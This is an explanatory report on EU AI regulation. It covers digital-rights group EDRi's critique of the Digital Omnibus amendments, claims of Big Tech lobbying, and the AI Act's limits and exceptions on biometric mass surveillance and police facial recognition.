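EDRi also criticises a new exception that lets companies process sensitive data, such as data on health or ethnicity, to find and correct bias in AI systems. It accepts the purpose but fears that using such data will become normal in AI development. EDRi's aims of protecting sensitive data and preventing discrimination conflict here, because a company can hardly test whether its hiring software disadvantages an ethnic group without knowing who belongs to it.

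The new bans made the law stricter. They cover AI systems that generate or manipulate child sexual abuse material or intimate images without consent. They followed the scandal over images made with X's chatbot Grok. EDRi calls the harms "real and severe" but objects to adding the bans through a law that the Commission had presented as technical simplification, when the AI Act already has a procedure for reviewing its list of banned practices.

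### Was it lobbying?

In January 2026, Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl's *How Big Tech shaped the EU's roll back of digital rights* compared the Commission's proposals with the positions of large technology companies and their associations. According to The Good Lobby's *What if the Digital Omnibus was written by the industry* (2026), seven of eight major changes to EU digital laws, including the AI Act, came close to what the industry wanted. The Business and Human Rights Centre invited Google, Meta, Microsoft and several trade associations to respond to the allegations (*EU NGOs accuse technology companies and associations of lobbying the EU*).

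The researchers arrived at seven out of eight by starting from the Commission's proposals and looking for matching demands. A fuller test would also start from the demands and count how many the Commission ignored. Matching positions can also have a common source. In a 2024 report on European competitiveness that the Commission had requested, Mario Draghi blamed complex regulation for holding companies back, and both officials and lobbyists have quoted the report since. The figure also describes only the proposal of November 2025. The law that Parliament and the Council adopted differs from that proposal, as what happened to the database shows.

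The timetable for general-purpose models is also hard to explain as a victory for Big Tech. The rules for these models are the ones that affect companies like Google most directly, and the Commission's powers to enforce them began on 2 August 2026 as planned. The Commission can now demand access to the most advanced models, but its evaluation unit has only 36 staff (Stan, 2026, *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*), and this shortage may help the companies more than any amendment.

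EDRi's argument about precedent does not depend on who caused the change. If the EU can reopen a law before it applies, a company that loses in the first negotiation has good reason to delay its preparations and lobby for a second. Companies that prepared on time have spent money on compliance unnecessarily, or at least earlier than they had to. The Jacques Delors Centre's *The EU's Digital Omnibus is heading in the wrong direction* (2026) also criticises the process, saying that the Commission proposed substantive changes without comprehensively assessing their effects and that the estimated savings are simplistic and one-sided.

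EDRi is less convincing on what the Commission should have done instead. It wanted guidance, resources and timely standards, which would have been good advice in 2024. By November 2025 the standards were late, and enforcement could not have produced them by August 2026. A short delay alone would have solved that problem without reopening the rules on the database or machinery.

Other critics believe that the amendment did too little. Vera Lúcia Raposo, a law scholar, considers the AI Act's demands on high-risk systems excessive. In *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, Raposo (2026) calls the changes "more cosmetic than real" and argues that the EU has only bought itself time, because companies will face the same burden in December 2027 that they would have faced in 2026. EDRi, by contrast, describes a rollback. Both are partly right, because most of the duties survived but people will have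 to wait longer for their protection. In *Europe's red-tape bonfire has pleased almost no one*, Stan (2026) reports that industry has complained that the wider deregulation drive is too slow.

### The Data Omnibus

The evidence of influence is stronger for the Data Omnibus, which is not yet law. AI developers train their models on huge amounts of text and images, much of it about identifiable people, and the Commission's proposal would make it easier for them to use such data without asking for consent. Max Schrems, the Austrian privacy campaigner, called the package the biggest attack on Europeans' digital rights in years, and 127 organisations criticised it in an open letter.

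At first the campaigners seemed to be winning. In early 2026 a group of governments, led by Cyprus as holder of the Council's rotating presidency, began to remove some of the Commission's proposals. In March, Martin Ruby, Meta's chief lobbyist for the Nordic countries, emailed a Danish official to say he had heard about this and ask for time to discuss it. *Die Kampagne von Big Tech gegen den Datenschutz in Europa* (Duffy, 2026), a study by LobbyControl and Corporate Europe Observatory, published the email. The industry also complained publicly, in a joint statement on the website of BSA, a software trade association, that the Cypriot drafts significantly weakened the goals of simplification.

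Ireland took over the presidency in July, and the Council agreed its position on 21 October 2026. The Council of the EU's *Digital rulebook* (2026) presents this position as simplifying the rules on data protection, privacy and the reporting of cyber incidents. Rudl (2026), in *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz*, describes it as weakening data protection and releasing personal data for AI training. According to Duffy, the Irish text restored many of the proposals that Cyprus had removed and contains much of the industry's central messaging.

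Ruby's email shows that Meta was following the drafts closely and felt able to ask an official for a conversation. It does not show that the conversation changed anything, and Denmark is one of 27 governments. The timing is suggestive, but the change of presidency explains much of it. Ireland hosts the European headquarters of several American technology companies and knows without being lobbied how important they are to its economy. The Brussels Times' *Leaked AI proposal, open letter, Google drinks* (2026) describes a reception that Google held in Brussels to mark the Irish presidency, while protesters across the street held signs reading "Shame on Ireland".

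Germany's support mattered as well, and it began before the Cypriot drafts. In November 2025 Amnesty International (2025) published a joint press release accusing the German government of pressing for far-reaching cuts to people's data rights when nearly all other governments wanted small changes at most. The release included a statement from Ella Jakubowska for EDRi. In September 2025 Germany's digital minister, Karsten Wildberger, had praised OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, in a speech and said that Germany wanted to give AI the training data it needs. Duffy treats this as a sign of whose interests Wildberger serves, but the speech is equally consistent with Wildberger believing that German companies need the same data.

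EDRi's *The Digital Omnibus is going on summer break. Your rights are not* (2026) warned in July that the Data Omnibus suffered from the same weak evidence and rushed process as the AI Omnibus. EDRi raised the subject again in a coalition letter on 19 November 2026, exactly a year after the Commission's proposal. Parliament and the Council must still agree on a common text, which gives companies and campaigners more time to lobby.

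## Did the AI Act ban biometric mass surveillance, and how do digital-rights groups judge it?

The AI Act bans part of what campaigners call biometric mass surveillance, the indiscriminate use of biometric technology on people in public spaces. Police may not use biometrics to identify passers-by in real time unless a national law allows it for one or more of three purposes. EDRi wanted a ban without exceptions. National governments were mainly responsible for the exceptions, so this part of the law is a poor example of Big Tech's power.

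Ella Jakubowska, not Penfrat, made EDRi's case on biometrics. She wrote EDRi's main guide to the subject and represented the group in a coalition's joint assessment of the final law. Neither document names Penfrat as a contributor.

### What the campaign demanded

EDRi campaigned through Reclaim Your Face, a coalition of European civil-society groups. In an open letter, EDRi and 52 other organisations asked members of the European Parliament to ban remote biometric identification in publicly accessible spaces. This technology identifies people at a distance by comparing bodily features, such as the face, with a database. The groups wrote that it "destroys the possibility of anonymity in public", according to Biometric Update's *Privacy advocates urge EU to prohibit ‘biometric mass surveillance’ with AI Act*. Anonymity matters most to protesters, who may stay at home if they expect the police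 to have a list of everyone at a demonstration, even if the police never use it.

The campaign also objected to the systems' errors. Jakubowska's EDRi guide, *How to fight Biometric Mass Surveillance after the AI Act* (2024), cites London trials in which live systems repeatedly misidentified people, especially black men, and were right only about 19% of the time. Police stopped people who tried to avoid the cameras or covered their faces, and fined some of them.

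Even good software can produce mostly false alerts, because nearly everyone who walks past a camera is innocent. Suppose 100,000 people pass through a station, one of them is wanted, and the software wrongly flags one innocent person in 1,000. Police would get about 100 false alerts and at most one correct one. If the error rate fell to one in 100,000, about half the alerts would be correct. Better software weakens the argument about errors, but it worsens the loss of anonymity because it tracks people more accurately.

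### The ban on live identification

The 2026 amendment left the biometric bans unchanged, according to Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a marked-up copy of the law. Police and anyone acting for them may not use "real-time" remote identification in publicly accessible spaces. "Real-time" includes short delays, so police cannot avoid the ban by waiting a minute before comparing faces. The ban covers only the use of these systems, so companies may still build and sell them.

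A country may allow its police to use live identification for any of these purposes:

- to search for missing people and for specific victims of abduction, trafficking or sexual exploitation
- to prevent a specific and imminent threat to life or physical safety, or a genuine threat of a terrorist attack
- to find or identify someone suspected of one of 16 kinds of serious crime, such as murder, rape or drug trafficking, if it carries a maximum sentence of at least four years in that country

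The country must first pass its own law, which can be stricter than the AI Act but not looser. The police must then assess the effect on fundamental rights and register the system in an EU database. For each use, they need approval from a judge or an independent authority, who must limit the use to the time, place and people strictly necessary. They must also notify the national data protection authority and the authority that supervises the AI Act. No decision with harmful legal effects for a person may rest on the system's output alone.

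In an emergency, police may start using the system without approval if they request it within 24 hours. If the judge refuses, they must stop and delete everything. They may also register the system late. According to Jakubowska's guide, they can also skip the rights assessment, but the Act contains no such exception.

### An example

Suppose police have identified a murder suspect, have her photograph, and believe she will take a train from a city's main station this evening. Whether they may scan travellers' faces to find her depends on the country and on how they do it.

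| What happens at the station | Position under the AI Act |
|---|---|
| Police search for her live this evening, in a country whose law permits it | Allowed, with approval |
| Police do the same in a country without such a law | Banned |
| Police scan travellers every day in case a wanted person passes | Banned |
| Police search live for a pickpocket | Banned, because ordinary theft is not a listed crime |
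| Police search yesterday's recordings for her | Allowed, under weaker rules that start in December 2027 |
| The station's private owner scans travellers for its own purposes | Outside this ban, but data protection law applies |
| A state agency scans travellers exclusively for national security | Outside the AI Act |

The first row is less certain than it looks. The law permits live identification only to "confirm the identity" of the person whom the police are targeting. Following the law professor Douwe Korff, EDRi argues that police must therefore already know whom they want, which rules out searches for no one in particular. This reading is reasonable, and it would allow the search in the example. EDRi also cites the Italian data protection authority's view that a search in a public space can never be "targeted", because the cameras scan everyone. If courts agreed, the exceptions would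 permit almost nothing, which the lawmakers who spent months negotiating them are unlikely to have intended.

### Recordings

The rule on recordings is much weaker. According to the European Commission's *Article 26*, police may search footage for a person suspected of any criminal offence, however short the sentence. They need approval from a judge or an administrative authority within 48 hours, except for the "initial identification" of a potential suspect from facts directly linked to the offence. Police with a picture of an unknown attacker could therefore run the face through a database without approval, but they would need it to search the rest of the city's footage for a suspect they had already identified.

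Svenja Hahn, a German liberal member of the European Parliament, complained that this loophole was not in the deal negotiators reached in early December 2023. It appeared two weeks later in the full legal text, according to Biometric Update's *AI Act facial recognition loopholes are an ‘attack on civil rights’*.

Jakubowska and two Amnesty International authors had argued against such searches in an April 2023 article for Euronews. They cited a 2019 burglary at a French logistics company, after which investigators used facial recognition on the security footage. Searching recordings can be as intrusive as live scanning, since it can reveal a person's movements over several weeks. But the case for allowing it is stronger than for live scanning, because investigators start from a crime that has already happened.

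The new rule now starts on 2 December 2027, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 26*. The article does not make police searches of recordings depend on a new national law, although Jakubowska's guide treats them as banned in practice until countries update their laws. Until the rule starts, the main EU limit is the existing data protection law for police, which lets them use biometric data only where strictly necessary.

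### Emotions, predictions, borders and national security

The AI Act bans software that infers people's emotions at work and in education, except for medical or safety reasons. Police and border authorities may use it, although EDRi considers the technology pseudoscience. The Act also bans systems that use biometric data to sort individuals by race, religion, political opinion or sexual orientation, but exempts police who label or filter lawfully acquired images. It bans the indiscriminate collection of images of faces from the internet or security cameras to build databases, with no exception for police.

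The ban on predictive policing is narrow. Police may not use AI to predict that someone will commit a crime based solely on a profile or personality traits. They may use it to support a human assessment that already rests on facts linked to a crime. The ban concerns predictions about individuals, so it does not cover forecasts of where burglaries are likely to happen.

Migrants get the least protection. Jakubowska's guide notes that borders and migration detention centres do not count as publicly accessible spaces, so the ban on live identification does not apply there. Border authorities register their high-risk systems only in a non-public section of the EU database. The EU's large migration databases do not have to comply with the Act until 2030, according to the coalition's joint assessment, Amnesty International's *EU’s AI Act fails to set gold standard for human rights* (2024).

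The exclusion for national security could matter more than any of these exceptions. The AI Act does not apply to systems used "exclusively" for military, defence or national security purposes, whether a public body or a company operates them. The coalition feared that governments would cite national security to introduce mass surveillance without the Act's safeguards. The word "exclusively" limits the exclusion, because a camera system that police also use for ordinary crime should remain under the Act. According to EDRi's *One year of the AI Act* (2025), the Commission's 2025 guidelines close what EDRi had called a dangerous loophole. The guidelines are not binding, so a court may have to decide how far the exclusion extends.

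### Who wanted the exceptions?

In June 2023 the European Parliament voted for a full ban on live biometric surveillance. When the December deal dropped the ban, Amnesty International blamed pressure from member states. Internal documents later supported that explanation. In *France spearheads member state campaign to dilute European AI regulation*, written for the news organisation Investigate Europe, Maggiore, Miñano and Schumann (2025) analysed more than 100 documents from closed meetings of the 27 governments' ambassadors.

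In November 2022 France's representative said that the exclusion of security and defence from the AI Act "must be maintained at all costs". Italy, Hungary, Romania, Sweden, the Czech Republic, Lithuania, Finland and Bulgaria later supported the French position. A year later France, Italy and five other countries asked for a longer list of crimes that would justify live identification. Greece wanted prisons and border zones left out of any ban. Denmark, the Netherlands, Portugal and Slovakia resisted extending the ban on emotion recognition to the police.

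The governments argued that police need these tools and that a total ban would be disproportionate. Spain's ambassador called predictive policing "an important tool for the effective work of law enforcement". France wanted police to be able to search for people by a badge or accessory that showed their religion or politics, if they were involved in violent extremism or posed a terrorist risk.

Their argument is strongest for an abducted child or an imminent attack, when police may have only hours and a camera might find the person before an officer could. EDRi answers that police have other methods and that live identification subjects everyone in the area to surveillance to find one person. A few hours seldom matter as much for crimes such as sabotage or environmental offences. EDRi advises campaigners to try first to remove those crimes from the lists of offences for which national laws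 permit live identification.

The minutes are good evidence of what governments asked for, but Maggiore and colleagues are less reliable on the final law. For example, they report that it stops shops from analysing customers' buying intentions, but its ban on emotion recognition covers only workplaces and educational institutions.

The documents show that in November 2023 the French delegation warned that without wider use of the technologies, companies might move to places where fundamental rights "did not play a role". Firms that sell surveillance systems benefit from the exceptions, and some may have lobbied interior ministries in meetings that these minutes would not record. But the investigation does not connect Amazon, Apple, Google, Meta or Microsoft with the exceptions. Governments were asking for powers for their own police, so they had reason to seek the exceptions without any company's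 prompting.

### EDRi's verdict in 2024

After the December deal, Jakubowska said that "some human rights safeguards have been won" but called the package on biometric surveillance and profiling "at best lukewarm", according to Common Dreams (2023). She objected mainly that the EU had for the first time taken steps to legalise live facial recognition in public. She described the bans as "full of holes" in Reclaim Your Face's *The future of our fight against biometric mass surveillance* (2024).

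The charge that the AI Act legalises biometric mass surveillance is only partly fair. The Act does not authorise any police force to use live identification, and it makes such use clearly illegal without a national law. Earlier data protection law did not explicitly ban the practice, although EDRi knew of no data protection authority that had ever approved it. But the Act also lists purposes that the EU has accepted, which makes it easier for governments to defend a national law allowing live identification.

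The coalition's joint assessment covered more than bans. It also judged the law by other protections that the groups wanted for people affected by AI:

- **Impact assessments.** The coalition says it persuaded lawmakers to require them. But users of high-risk systems must only list the risks and say what they will do if harm occurs, and they need not consult the people affected.
- **Public registers.** Public authorities must register the high-risk systems they use. Private companies that use such systems need not, and the public cannot see the entries for policing and migration.
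- **Redress.** People can complain to a national authority and ask for an explanation of some decisions. The coalition doubted that the authorities would be able to enforce the law effectively.

EDRi's "silver linings" were mostly opportunities for later campaigns. The Act allows governments to ban remote identification completely, and Jakubowska thought Austria and Germany were the most likely to do so. Austria had formally objected that the exceptions were too broad. Jakubowska also valued the principle that some uses of AI are unacceptable in a democracy, which she said industry and conservative lawmakers had opposed. When the Act took effect in August 2024, the coalition called for national bans on remote biometric identification, strong supervisors and an end to the blanket exclusion for national security, according to ARTICLE 19's *EU modest step taken as AI law comes into effect* (2024).

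### Enforcement since February 2025

The bans faced their first serious test in March 2025, a month after they began to apply, when Hungary changed its law to permit live facial recognition against protesters, including people attending Budapest Pride, and for minor offences. EDRi considers this a breach of the AI Act. If its description is accurate, the case is strong, because neither attending a march nor committing a minor offence is comparable to the serious crimes on the Act's list. By August 2025 the EU had not intervened, despite repeated appeals from civil-society groups.

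The Czech government approved a plan to legalise automated facial recognition at international airports. The EDRi member Iuridicum Remedium accuses the interior ministry of trying to circumvent the AI Act, according to Reclaim Your Face's *On the ground*. It warns that almost anyone could come under surveillance and that the system could spread to other public spaces.

The Commission reacted faster to Italy, where the government was preparing a decree to implement the AI Act, with rules on police facial recognition in public places. In July 2026 a Commission spokesperson said the EU did not want AI to monitor people's daily movements and called this "a clear ban", as Sky TG24's *Riconoscimento facciale, Ue* (2026) reports. A parliamentary committee postponed its vote, while government sources insisted Italy would respect EU law.

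On 4 August the government approved an amended decree that requires checks by both a prosecutor and a judge and rules out a permanent biometric archive. Police must delete images after seven days, according to il Giornale's *Via libera del governo al decreto sul riconoscimento facciale* (2026). The Commission's warning probably helped bring about the changes, but two of the governing parties had also been arguing over the text. Vinciguerra (2026) points out in *Riconoscimento facciale e intelligenza artificiale, più garanzie. Tutto il decreto* that the basic design for facial recognition did not change.

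*Italy switches on real-time facial recognition as EU calculates risk* (McConvey, 2026) reports that Italy had started using live facial recognition by 1 October. This is close to what EDRi feared in 2024, since the decree that implemented the AI Act also gave police their rules for facial recognition. Italy's safeguards are stricter than the Act requires in at least one respect, the double check by prosecutor and judge, but they do not resolve EDRi's basic objection that the cameras scan everyone who walks past.
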